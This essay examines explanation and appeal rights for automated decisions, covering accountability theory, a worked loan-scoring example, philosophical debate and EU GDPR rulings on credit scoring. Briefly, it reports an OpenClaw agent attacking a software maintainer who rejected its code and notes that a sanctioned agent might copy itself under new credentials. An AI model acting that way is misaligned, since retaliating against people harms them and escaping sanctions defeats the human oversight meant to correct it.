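# Explanation and appeal rights for automated decisions: what accountability to people requires of AI systems

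## What does it mean for an AI system to be accountable to people?

Accountability to people means that those affected by an AI system should be able to find out why it treated them as it did, object, and have somebody answer for the result. In 2018, Google published seven principles for its work on AI, the fourth of which was "Be accountable to people". Under this principle, Google promised to design systems with "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", and to keep its technologies under "appropriate human direction and control".

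Accountability matters most where software makes decisions about people. Lenders, employers, insurers and welfare offices use software to settle applications and claims, or to produce a result that a member of staff then mostly follows. Both outcomes are automated decisions. The decision-subject is the person the decision concerns. The deployer is the organisation that uses the software to decide, and is often not the developer that built it.

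Google has since dropped much of its wording. In February 2025 it replaced the seven principles with three: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The page now called *Our AI Principles* still commits the company to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". This keeps feedback and replaces human direction and control with oversight, but it drops explanations, appeal and the phrase "accountable to people". In its *Responsible AI* announcement, Google gave general reasons, none specific to appeals: AI had become a general-purpose technology, other bodies had published common frameworks, and countries were competing for leadership. Lack of explainability is still among the risks that Google maps before a launch, according to its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), but that does not entitle anyone outside the company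 to an explanation.

The old promise was weak anyway. The word "appropriate" qualified both halves, and Google wrote in an early policy paper, *Responsible Development of AI*, that how it could deliver its principles often depended on what was technologically possible. A similar principle from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, is still in place. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised in 2024) is not legally binding, but it calls for information that enables people adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its output.

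### A loan refusal

An invented case will make the terms concrete. Ana applies for a loan, and the lender runs her application through a model, a rule that turns information about a person into an output. Developers usually derive such rules from records of past cases. Each item of information that the model takes in is a feature. This model has four: yearly income, the debt-to-income ratio (the share of income that goes on repaying debts), years at the current address, and missed payments on the applicant's credit file. Its output is a score, a single number:

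Score = 600 + 2 × income in thousands − 2 × debt-to-income ratio in per cent + 10 × years at address − 30 × missed payments on file

The lender compares the score with a threshold, the lowest score it accepts, which is 540.

| Feature | Ana's value | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | | 600 |
| Income | 28 thousand | +56 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45 per cent | −90 |
| Years at address | 1 | +10 |
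| Missed payments on file | 2 | −60 |
| Score | | 516 |

The lender refuses Ana because her score is 24 points below its threshold of 540. The model and the threshold are separate choices. A software company may have decided how the model awards points, but somebody at the lender chose the threshold, and Ana would have had her loan if it had been 510.

Anyone who can multiply can check this refusal, but real models are often far harder to read. A model may combine hundreds of features so that the effect of one depends on the values of the others, and no feature is worth a fixed number of points. Kun (2025) points out in *Can AI be Accountable?* that much of today's AI is a black box even to professionals. A lender that buys its model may know little more about it than the applicant does.

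### An actor and a forum

AI researchers mostly start from the definition of accountability in Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an article about the institutions of the European Union. Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a person or a body such as a court. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" is a loose word of praise, close to "responsible" or "open".

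Much of what is called accountability does not meet this definition. If Ana's lender published its formula on its website, it would be transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody in particular would be examining what it did. If it asked customers for their views before adopting the model, it would be consulting them, but consultation happens before the decision and doesn't require the lender to justify anything.

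Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, and some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, because without it the actor is only providing information. But Bovens prefers the milder word "consequences", since ombudsmen, for instance, often get people redress even though they cannot punish anyone. The forum may also block or amend the actor's decision, and this kind of consequence matters most to Ana, who presumably wants the loan rather than a fine for the lender.

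Kun finds the same parts in Magna Carta. In 1215 the English barons were to elect twenty-five of themselves as a forum. Any four of these could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by armed force. Kun also adds a step that most descriptions of accountability leave out, which is to update the AI system. Kun argues that the purpose of holding anyone to account is to improve their later conduct.

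None of this settles whether a lender owes Ana such a relation. That depends on moral argument and on the law where she lives.

### Why the software cannot be the actor

A model can fill only part of the actor's role in accountability, although phrases such as "accountable AI" suggest that it can be the actor. Software can supply information about a decision, and a chatbot can reply to questions. But a model has no obligations, and nothing anyone does to it is a consequence for it. AI systems cannot be sued, punished or made to feel remorse. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that better engineering or regulation will not change this, because the systems lack capacities that accountability requires.

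The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that once people have a computer to blame, they stop looking for the humans behind it. She compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits the warning and objects to the slogan "accountable algorithms" for the same reason, since it shifts the duty from developers, owners and operators to a piece of technology. *Follow the Norm* (2026) notes that users increasingly treat human-seeming systems as accountable persons, so the temptation to blame the computer may be growing.

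Air Canada came close to making the argument before a tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with the airline after a grandmother's death, and a chatbot on its website suggested that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* recounts that staff later told Moffatt they could not. The airline denied liability and, in the tribunal's paraphrase, suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this in February 2024. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, according to a passage reproduced by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, Mondaq reports. The sum was small and the case concerned wrong information rather than an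 automated decision, but the reasoning extends easily to a lender that says "the system refused you".

Some researchers are open to software taking the actor's role. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that authorities could require AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they do. If an agent had no identifiable owner, the agent itself would be treated as the defendant, much as ships are in maritime law. The paper concedes that an agent under sanction might copy itself and obtain new credentials, which is a serious difficulty. A deposit can compensate a victim, but the person or company that provided it bears the loss, so a human party is still involved. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes a research agenda on what an agent would need in order to take part in accountability relations itself.

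That leaves the many people and organisations around the software. Cooper and colleagues follow a model from framing the task (for example, granting loans) through choosing the data and type of model, training it repeatedly and selecting a "best" version, to monitoring it after launch. Different people may handle each stage, and parts of the model may come from another company. A fault in Ana's score could have entered at any stage. Bovens, who describes the same problem of "many hands" in public bodies, notes that courts often get round it by holding the organisation answerable as a whole, without working out which official did what.

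The lender, as deployer, should answer to Ana, and the developer should answer for what only it could know or fix, such as how it trained the model. This is probably the only workable approach for someone in Ana's position, because she cannot audit a supply chain but knows who refused her. Google's 2018 promise to design systems that provide for appeal was mainly a developer's promise. A developer can do that much, but a lender that uses the system has to find somebody to hear the appeals.

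Nguyen and colleagues think that some arrangements contain no one able to answer for the system's actions, and that only changing the arrangement can fix this. They drew up 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, then applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They found 17 of the 20 conditions the questions test for. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code, and no one could trace the person running the agent. Lending is an easier case because a lender has a name, an address and assets. The more likely failure there is that the lender blames the software or its supplier.

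### Accountable to whom?

A lender can be fully accountable to others without having to answer to Ana. Bovens lists five kinds of forum to which public bodies answer: political bodies such as parliaments; courts; auditors and inspectors; professional associations; and clients, citizens and interest groups. Each applies its own criteria, so they may judge the same conduct differently.

Similarly, a private lender's owners want to know whether the model keeps bad loans down. A regulator may look at error rates across all applicants, and a court at whether the lender broke a rule. All of them could be satisfied even if Ana was refused because of a mistake in her file, since a model with a low error rate still makes errors, and an average does not show which applicants were affected. Cooper and colleagues raise the related difficulty of deciding whether an account is owed to a whole group for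 which a model has a higher risk of error, or only to the member it actually harmed.

Researchers disagree about whether a person like Ana is a forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes a triangle in which developers and operators are the actors, regulators are the forum, and the public is a third party that often exerts influence through the courts. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) counts harmed individuals as a forum, alongside users, operators and regulators. If Ana is a forum, the lender owes her an answer. Otherwise, she must hope that a regulator takes an interest in cases like hers.

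The user of lending software is the lender or its employee, not Ana, so a promise to users may not cover the decision-subject. Google's revised principles include aligning with "user goals", among other things, and in Ana's case those would be the lender's goals. Even the old wording, "Be accountable to people", could be applied to people other than decision-subjects. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives an example in which a translation team was advised to publish a data card, a structured document on how it had made and tested a dataset. The card helps other researchers, but it gives no answer to anyone about whom a system has made a decision.

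An individual is also a weak forum. Bovens doubts that panels of clients and citizens amount to full accountability, since they often lack any power to judge or sanction. Ana can question the lender and think badly of it, but she can do no more than that. However, someone other than the forum can impose the consequences. Audit offices, for example, expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister. Similarly, Ana needs someone with authority over the decision to act on her objection.

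### Feedback, explanation, recourse, contestation and appeal

Five terms describe what a deployer might offer her, and writers on AI often run them together.

Feedback is information that a person sends to the deployer, which is free to use or ignore it. For example, Ana fills in a form to say that counting years at an address disadvantages people who move for work.

An explanation gives the reasons for the decision. For example, the lender tells Ana that her debt-to-income ratio lowered her score by 90 points and her missed payments lowered it by 60.

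Recourse is what a person can change about their situation to get a better decision next time. If Ana pays off debts until her ratio falls from 45 to 33 per cent, and nothing else changes, her score rises to exactly 540.

Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong and asking for a review or reversal. Ana does this when she writes that one of the two missed payments was somebody else's and that she would have scored 546 without it.

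In an appeal, someone with the power to change the contested decision examines it again. A credit officer checks the payment record, finds that Ana is right, and grants the loan.

Recourse treats the refusal as correct and leaves Ana to change her circumstances, whereas contestation lets her challenge the refusal and ask the lender to change it. A lender can offer ample recourse without any means of contestation, but advice to reduce her debts won't help Ana if the lender's records wrongly show a missed payment. Contestation is also weak without an appeal, since a complaint may go to someone who can apologise but cannot change the result.

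Under Bovens's definition, feedback is not accountability, and neither is consultation, because the deployer doesn't have to justify its decision or face any consequences. An explanation provides the justification, and an appeal adds judgement and consequences. By this standard, Google's 2025 revision removed the parts of its promise, explanation and appeal, that would have made the company answer to the person affected. It kept feedback, which requires less of a company, and human oversight, which an organisation can exercise without explaining itself to anyone outside.

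## Why would anyone be owed an explanation or an appeal?

Most decisions come with no duty to explain them. A host, for example, doesn't owe reasons to the people left off a guest list. So anyone who thinks a lender owes Ana an explanation has to show why turning her down is different. Some philosophers point to what Ana needs to look after her own interests, and others to the lender's power. Lawyers have an older idea, due process, which also covers appeals.

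### Acting for oneself

The best-known argument comes from Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's general account of rights. A right burdens decision-makers by restricting what they may do, so a proposed right must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, and do so better than the alternatives. The burden must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject it.

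Vredenburgh calls the interest informed self-advocacy, meaning the ability to have a say in the rules, plan one's life to satisfy them, and get mistakes corrected. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, can do none of this because he knows neither the charge against him nor the law. The argument applies only to hierarchies that people cannot realistically avoid, because those hierarchies either coerce people or distribute goods that matter for justice. Ana can avoid one lender, but perhaps not credit altogether. Opacity threatens this interest, and an old-fashioned bureaucracy can be as opaque as a model.

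It is harder to show that explanations protect this interest better than anything else would. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied in 2012 and 2013 for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. Every application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces job discrimination law.

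Behm never got an explanation, but a single piece of evidence was enough for a complaint. Vredenburgh replies that this doesn't show people can do without explanations, because most people in Behm's position do not have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score probably won't know that employers treat the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one. To object, she needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant. That seems right, although an explanation would not have replaced the father's legal training either.

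Vredenburgh acknowledges that useful explanations can be hard to provide. A simple explanation may be too crude to use, a detailed one may be unintelligible, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh therefore argues that decision-makers should state the main rules and the reasons for them, and that people should have access to free experts, much as welfare claimants have caseworkers. An expert who sees many rejected applicants can also spot a pattern that no single applicant could see.

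For Ana, this means the lender would have to give her not only a list of points but also its reason for giving ten points for each year at an address. It would not have to trace every step of the computation. Vredenburgh thinks there is no right to explanation when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high and the decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, the right rules out procedures so opaque that people cannot learn how to satisfy them. Vredenburgh notes that US law treats credit as high-stakes by requiring reasons for every adverse decision, whereas a single job application matters less. People also need a way to appeal, because an explanation alone cannot overturn a decision, and they need the explanation to tell whether they have grounds for an appeal.

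### Answering for power

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Seth Lazar (2022) asks what justifies the power of a decision-maker such as a lender. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you, and argues that AI lets fewer people hold more of it. In his view, good results are not enough to justify that power. The powerful must also keep within limits, follow known rules and treat like cases alike, and their right to hold power must come from authorisation by the people subject to it.

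Lazar argues that nobody can meet these conditions in secret. Suppose a town appoints a thousand litter constables by secret random draw and keeps no record of their names. If one orders you to pick up some litter, you cannot tell whether they are a real constable or an impostor, so it is doubtful that the order gives you any reason to obey. People must be able to check that the powerful are acting properly, and they need explanations to do so.

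On this view, the lender owes an account mainly to the political community and only secondarily to Ana. An account of the whole system may be enough. If publishing the details would help people game the system, the lender can give the account to the public's representatives instead, and Ana might never see it.

It is also unclear how much of the argument applies to a private lender. Lazar distinguishes public authorities, which act in the public's name, from companies that do a public job on its behalf, such as platforms that enforce copyright law, and from ordinary companies, which only have the public's permission to operate. Ordinary companies must still be able to show that they have this permission, but the standards of fair procedure may not apply to them. Ana's lender looks like an ordinary company. Lazar's argument is therefore strong against a welfare office but rather weak against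 the lender, whereas Vredenburgh's covers both.

Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that some philosophers doubt self-advocacy is basic enough to support a right. Among them are Grant, Behrends and Basl, who ask what decision-makers owe beyond transparency. Huang and Grote cite them for the point that an unreliable model will almost inevitably fail to be fair or legitimate. If years at an address turned out to be unrelated to repayment, Ana would have a complaint about the lender using them at all, and a clear explanation wouldn't answer it.

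### Correcting errors and being heard

Due process is the legal principle that officials must follow a fair procedure when they take something important from a person. In due process, reasons and appeals depend on each other. According to *The Problem of Opacity* (2020), higher courts look for errors in the reasons a judge gave, and a judge's failure to give reasons can itself be a ground of appeal.

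People value such procedures both because they correct errors and because they let the person speak, and a procedure can do one without the other. If the lender rechecked every credit file overnight, it could raise Ana's score to 546 without hearing from her. If her file were accurate, a hearing would leave her score at 516, but she might still reasonably resent being refused without a chance to make her case.

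In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court set out a test for how much procedure a person is due. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after a paper review and offered him a full hearing only afterwards. The Court held that this was enough after weighing three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

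The Constitution's due process clauses bind public authorities and not private lenders, but anyone can borrow the test to compare decisions.

| | Ana's loan refusal | A film recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | Access to credit | An evening's viewing, and she can choose another film |
| Risk of error, and value of more procedure | One wrong entry takes off 30 points and she is 24 short; checking the record would reveal it | Poor suggestions are common, but an appeal would achieve little more than a "not interested" button |
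| Cost | Some staff time for each review | Reviewers for an enormous number of trivial suggestions |

These factors support an explanation and an appeal for the loan, but at most a way to give feedback for the film. The Court used no formula, but some invented figures show how the factors interact. Suppose that 5 of every 100 refusals are due to a mistake on file, that a review would catch 4 of them, that each wrongful refusal does $1,000 of harm, and that a review costs $20. Reviewing all 100 would cost $2,000 and prevent $4,000 of harm. If only one refusal in 100 were mistaken, the reviews would still cost $2,000 but prevent at most $1,000 of harm. Reviewing only on request would cost less, but it would miss people who do not know about the mistake.

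The test has two gaps. It gives no obvious weight to being heard for its own sake, so under it a hearing that never changed a result would seem worthless. It also applies to only one person at a time. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines YouTube recommending a conspiracy video because people who watch such videos are more likely to binge. No viewer loses enough to deserve an appeal, but the recommendations together may do serious social harm. The duty to the political community that Lazar describes suits this case better than a right for each viewer.

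### Is it too much to ask?

Taylor shares many of these concerns but doubts that they support a right. In complex systems, it may be impossible to identify reliably which factors determined a decision. Even when it is possible, people may need to know something else. If a lender refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history, she may want to know whether the lender treats loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing or of wealth. That is a question about reasons, and Taylor thinks that asking software for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. Finally, a right to explanation would expose companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced. Taylor would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich.

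The model's lack of reasons is a weaker objection than it seems, because somebody at the lender chose to use loan history and presumably had a reason. Taylor accepts that software may reflect its owner's reasons but objects that companies usually keep these secret too. However, companies can change this policy, and laws can forbid it. Lazar adds that it is already technically possible to explain which rules, evidence and people were involved. Outcomes also matter, but averages hide errors in single cases such as Ana's, and Taylor admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

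Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases such a right is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in science policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Ana could find the false missed payment in her credit file without an explanation from the lender. But unless she knows that the entry took off 30 points, she can't know that it led the lender to refuse her the loan. How often this happens is an empirical question that depends partly on how many lenders keep their scoring secret.

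Another worry is that ordinary people could not use the explanations they were given. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the field, which most people lack. Counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change, are easier to follow. Huang and Grote point out that children learn to reason this way between the ages of five and twelve. But they doubt that such explanations are very good at revealing errors in the data, and what a person needs to prove a decision wrong is a separate problem.

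Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people are given information that creates only the illusion of a remedy. They observe that individual rights in privacy law have long put an unreasonable burden on the average person, and they want more attention paid to other measures, such as impact assessments and agencies that act for users. Vredenburgh's free experts would reduce this burden, but only if somebody pays for them. Without that help, a right to explanation would mostly benefit people with time, education or easy access to a lawyer.

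### Are human deciders any easier to understand?

Taylor's comparison with bank managers is part of a longer dispute about whether it is fair to demand more of software than of people. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics of opaque AI overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer can give reasons for a decision, but those reasons may have had little to do with it. The officer may have taken to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and thought of the reasons afterwards. Similarly, a judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

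Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation but object to demands to see a system's inner workings. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain behaviour by physical make-up, by design, or by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a home, that reason explains her choice without any account of her neurons. They argue that explanations of software's decisions should likewise give the sort of reasons that people give each other, such as how much each factor counted. For Ana, the table of points would be enough. Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to depend on the stakes and not on who or what decides, though they would accept stricter rules for AI that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

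Researchers quoted in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, go further and warn that stricter standards for algorithms that are more accurate than people could harm social welfare. According to the magazine, though, there must be clear evidence in each field that the algorithms are more accurate. Lenders will find this evidence hard to provide for applicants they refuse, such as Ana, because they never learn whether those applicants would have repaid.

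In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill restates the argument of Zerilli and colleagues as two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that it should be more transparent. Hill grants the first for the sake of argument and rejects the second. People are opaque in similar ways, and those ways are fairly stable over time, so we know roughly what to expect of them. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly. A prejudiced loan officer will probably be prejudiced in familiar ways, whereas a model's discrimination may take new forms and be hidden in new ways. Hill concludes that any decider whose hidden processes are less stable, uniform and safe should meet a stricter standard, and that this is not a double standard.

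Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard for machines and people in certain situations. They argue that when a technical detail makes a machine malfunction, only an explanation of its design will make sense of what it did. Suppose a fault in the lender's software counted a single missed payment twice. The lender could correctly tell Ana that missed payments had lowered her score by 60 points, but someone would have to inspect the software to find out why they had lowered it that much. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without pursuing the point, that people, unlike machines, have a right to privacy that protects them from intrusive questions.

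Several of the arguments for explanation don't require holding machines and people to different standards. Vredenburgh's applies to any opaque institution, and *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) holds that an opaque procedure can threaten a person's autonomy whether a human or a machine carries it out. Lazar notes that officials can explain which procedure they followed and what evidence they used without examining their private motives. A post on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, recommends keeping the existing human standard for government decisions because the agency then remains fully responsible, however it reached the result.

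Much of the dispute goes away once it is clear who is asking. Ana mainly needs the reasons a good loan officer would give her, and Zerilli and colleagues would grant her those. An investigator who suspects a fault or hidden discrimination needs access to the design, and on this point Hill, Günther and Kasirzadeh have the better case. Zerilli and colleagues object that scrutiny keeps bad motives in check and that machines, unlike people, have none, but the lender that chose the model and set the threshold does have motives. The model also applies to every applicant, while a loan officer's private hunches do not automatically do so.

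## What rights does European law give against an automated decision?

European Union law already provides much of what these arguments support. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs how organisations use information about people, and several of its provisions concern decisions that software makes alone. It binds private lenders as well as welfare offices, so Ana could rely on it if she lived in an EU country. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, and the Court of Justice of the European Union is the final authority on how to interpret it.

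### When the rules apply

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has legal effects. Refusing a loan will usually count as similarly significant, and Recital 71 gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. (Recitals are introductory notes that help courts interpret a law but aren't binding on their own.) A film recommendation isn't significant enough to count. Article 22 covers Ana's refusal if the lender's software rejects everyone who scores below 540 and nobody looks at the file, but it generally doesn't if a credit officer weighs up her case and could reach a different result.

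The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right. It therefore protects Ana without her having to claim it, and a lender can break it even if no applicant objects.

The prohibition has three exceptions. A deployer may let software decide alone if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Ana's lender would probably rely on the contract exception, but the necessity requirement is demanding. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, deployers should consider whether a less intrusive method would work. A lender that receives thousands of applications an hour can argue that its staff could never read them all, but one that receives ten a day would struggle to make that argument. Consent is also hard to rely on, since people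 must give it freely, and Ana has little freedom if the lender offers no other way to apply.

A deployer that relies on a contract or on consent must also provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automated decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply if the software uses sensitive information, such as health records.

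Three other articles entitle people to information. Article 13 applies when a deployer collects data from the person, as when Ana types in her income, and Article 14 applies when it gets data from elsewhere, such as a record of missed payments from a credit agency. Article 15 lets Ana request the information, even after the refusal. All three require a deployer that makes decisions covered by Article 22 to disclose that it does so and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. An Article 15 request would also get Ana a copy of her data, where she could spot the missed payment that was not hers.

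### The dispute over a right to explanation

None of these articles mentions an explanation of a decision. That phrase appears only in Recital 71, which lists it among the safeguards a person should have. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR created no right to such an explanation. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it made a specific decision. Deployers must give the information under Articles 13 and 14 before any decision exists, so it can only be general. They took Article 15 to require nothing more, because it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences. Lawmakers had also considered putting explanation into the binding text but left it in the recital.

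Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and should at least enable them to use their other rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted that the two kinds of account are so separate. A model normally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who knows how it works and what went into it can work out the specific result. The lender's formula, for example, is general information, but Ana can use it with her own four values to calculate her 516 points and see where she lost them. This is less practical for a model with hundreds of interacting features, because no applicant could do the calculation.

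Some national courts took the broader view first. On 4 April 2023, in three cases brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the companies' algorithms. Metikoš (2023) wrote in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the rulings had major consequences for the disputed right.

### The credit agency and the lender

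The Court of Justice first had to decide who makes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency about her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but refused to disclose which items it had used and how it had weighted them. SCHUFA argued that these details were trade secrets, and that it only supplied information while its customers made the decisions.

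On 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case said that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. According to a Dutch parliamentary document, the ruling applies even where a human makes the final decision.

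The Court reasoned that protection would otherwise have a gap. The agency would owe no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender would owe one it could not give because it didn't know how the agency had arrived at the score. This is a legal answer to the problem of "many hands" that Bovens describes. It is still unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A lender that uses the score as one of several real considerations might keep both companies outside Article 22.

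### Why a formula is not an explanation

The Court settled the dispute about explanation on 27 February 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing ten euros a month (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile operator had refused the contract to a customer, known as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough. CK won an order for meaningful information about the logic involved, but the agency gave her very little. When she tried to have the order enforced, Vienna's city authorities said the agency had already done enough.

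The Court held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of how an automated decision was made. The deployer must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" when it used the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile. Like Selbst and Powles, the judges relied on the purpose of the right, because people cannot effectively express their view or contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were correct that a recital cannot create a right, but the Court found the right to an explanation in Article 15, which is binding.

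The GDPR also requires deployers to explain decisions concisely, intelligibly and in plain language. The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

The formula behind Ana's score is simple enough for some applicants to use, but a short message would help her more. The lender could write that her two missed payments lowered her score by 60 points, that she would have scored 546 with only one, and that it lends to applicants who score at least 540. That would point her to the disputed entry. Advice to cut her debts would also fit the Court's suggestion, but it would not point her to that entry.

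The right clearly applies to decisions covered by Article 22, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers decisions in which software plays a smaller part. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least in those cases", which can be read as leaving room for others. Enforcing the right can also take a great deal of work. Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract of ten euros a month through an authority and several courts, as CK did.

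### The Dutch draft guidance

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on what an explanation should contain in practice, and it took comments until 26 May. PPC Land still described them as a draft in August, and the authority appears not to have published a final version by early December. The guidelines show how one active regulator reads the law, but courts need not agree with them.

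The Dutch data protection authority distinguishes general from specific explanations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Every applicant should receive a general explanation without asking, usually before the decision, for instance while filling in the form. It covers the categories of data the deployer may use and how much weight the factors carry overall. A specific explanation describes how one person's decision was made, including the data used, the weight of each factor in that case, intermediate results such as scores, and how the data led to the outcome.

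Ana would have to request the specific explanation. The lender would normally have a month to answer, and up to two more if the request was complex, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site. This favours people who know their rights. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the authority published in the same month, nearly two in five did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision.

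The draft also advises deployers to start with a short overview, let the person click through to more detail, and avoid "may", "could" and "possibly", which an Amsterdam court had found too unclear. One example of a bad explanation is that the applicant scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". The improved version is that the lender rejected the application and that the amount requested had the greatest influence on the decision.

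How much a deployer can explain depends on its model, and the authority describes a scale from readable to opaque. The most readable models are small, and a person can follow their steps. The draft's example predicts the price of a house in Groningen as 100,000 euros plus 5,000 for every square metre. In such a model, changing a feature has a proportionate effect, always in the same direction, and few features interact. Ana's lender uses a model of this kind, since every missed payment takes off 30 points whatever her income.

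Larger models with many variables are in the middle of the scale from transparent to opaque. Deployers can make some of them partly transparent with separate techniques that estimate how much each factor contributed or find what would have changed the result. The authority warns that these techniques may need to be supplemented with further information. It cites a study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person to check it. For models at the opaque end, the authority knows of no technique that is good enough, and it does not accept a language model's account of itself as an explanation.

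A lender therefore has to consider explanation before it chooses a model. If it cannot explain a model's decisions, it should not let the model make significant decisions alone. The Court has not explicitly stated a rule this strict, but the rule follows naturally from the judgment in CK's case, because a deployer cannot escape a duty by choosing software that makes the duty impossible to perform.

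In an example from the draft, a man in Finland asked why an automated system had refused him a loan, and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. He could not have found this discrimination by checking his own data for mistakes.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies that withhold explanations mainly argue that competitors could copy their models and applicants could manipulate them. Both concerns can be legitimate. A good scoring model costs money to develop, and a fraud check may stop working once fraudsters know what it checks.

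Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a trade secret. In CK's case, the Court held that a country may not decide in advance how to balance trade secrets against a person's right of access. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

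This procedure takes the decision about what to disclose away from the company, which has an interest in secrecy. But an official may see the weights while Ana does not. She would have to bring a complaint or a lawsuit to get even that far, so a company that refuses every request can expect most people to give up.

The Dutch draft lets a deployer limit an explanation to protect secrecy or prevent gaming, but only if it identifies a concrete risk rather than a general worry. The deployer may not refuse to explain anything at all. It must disclose as much as it can, for example by describing what the algorithm does without revealing the algorithm itself. It must also tell the person that it has limited the explanation, why it did so, and that they can complain to the authority or go to court.

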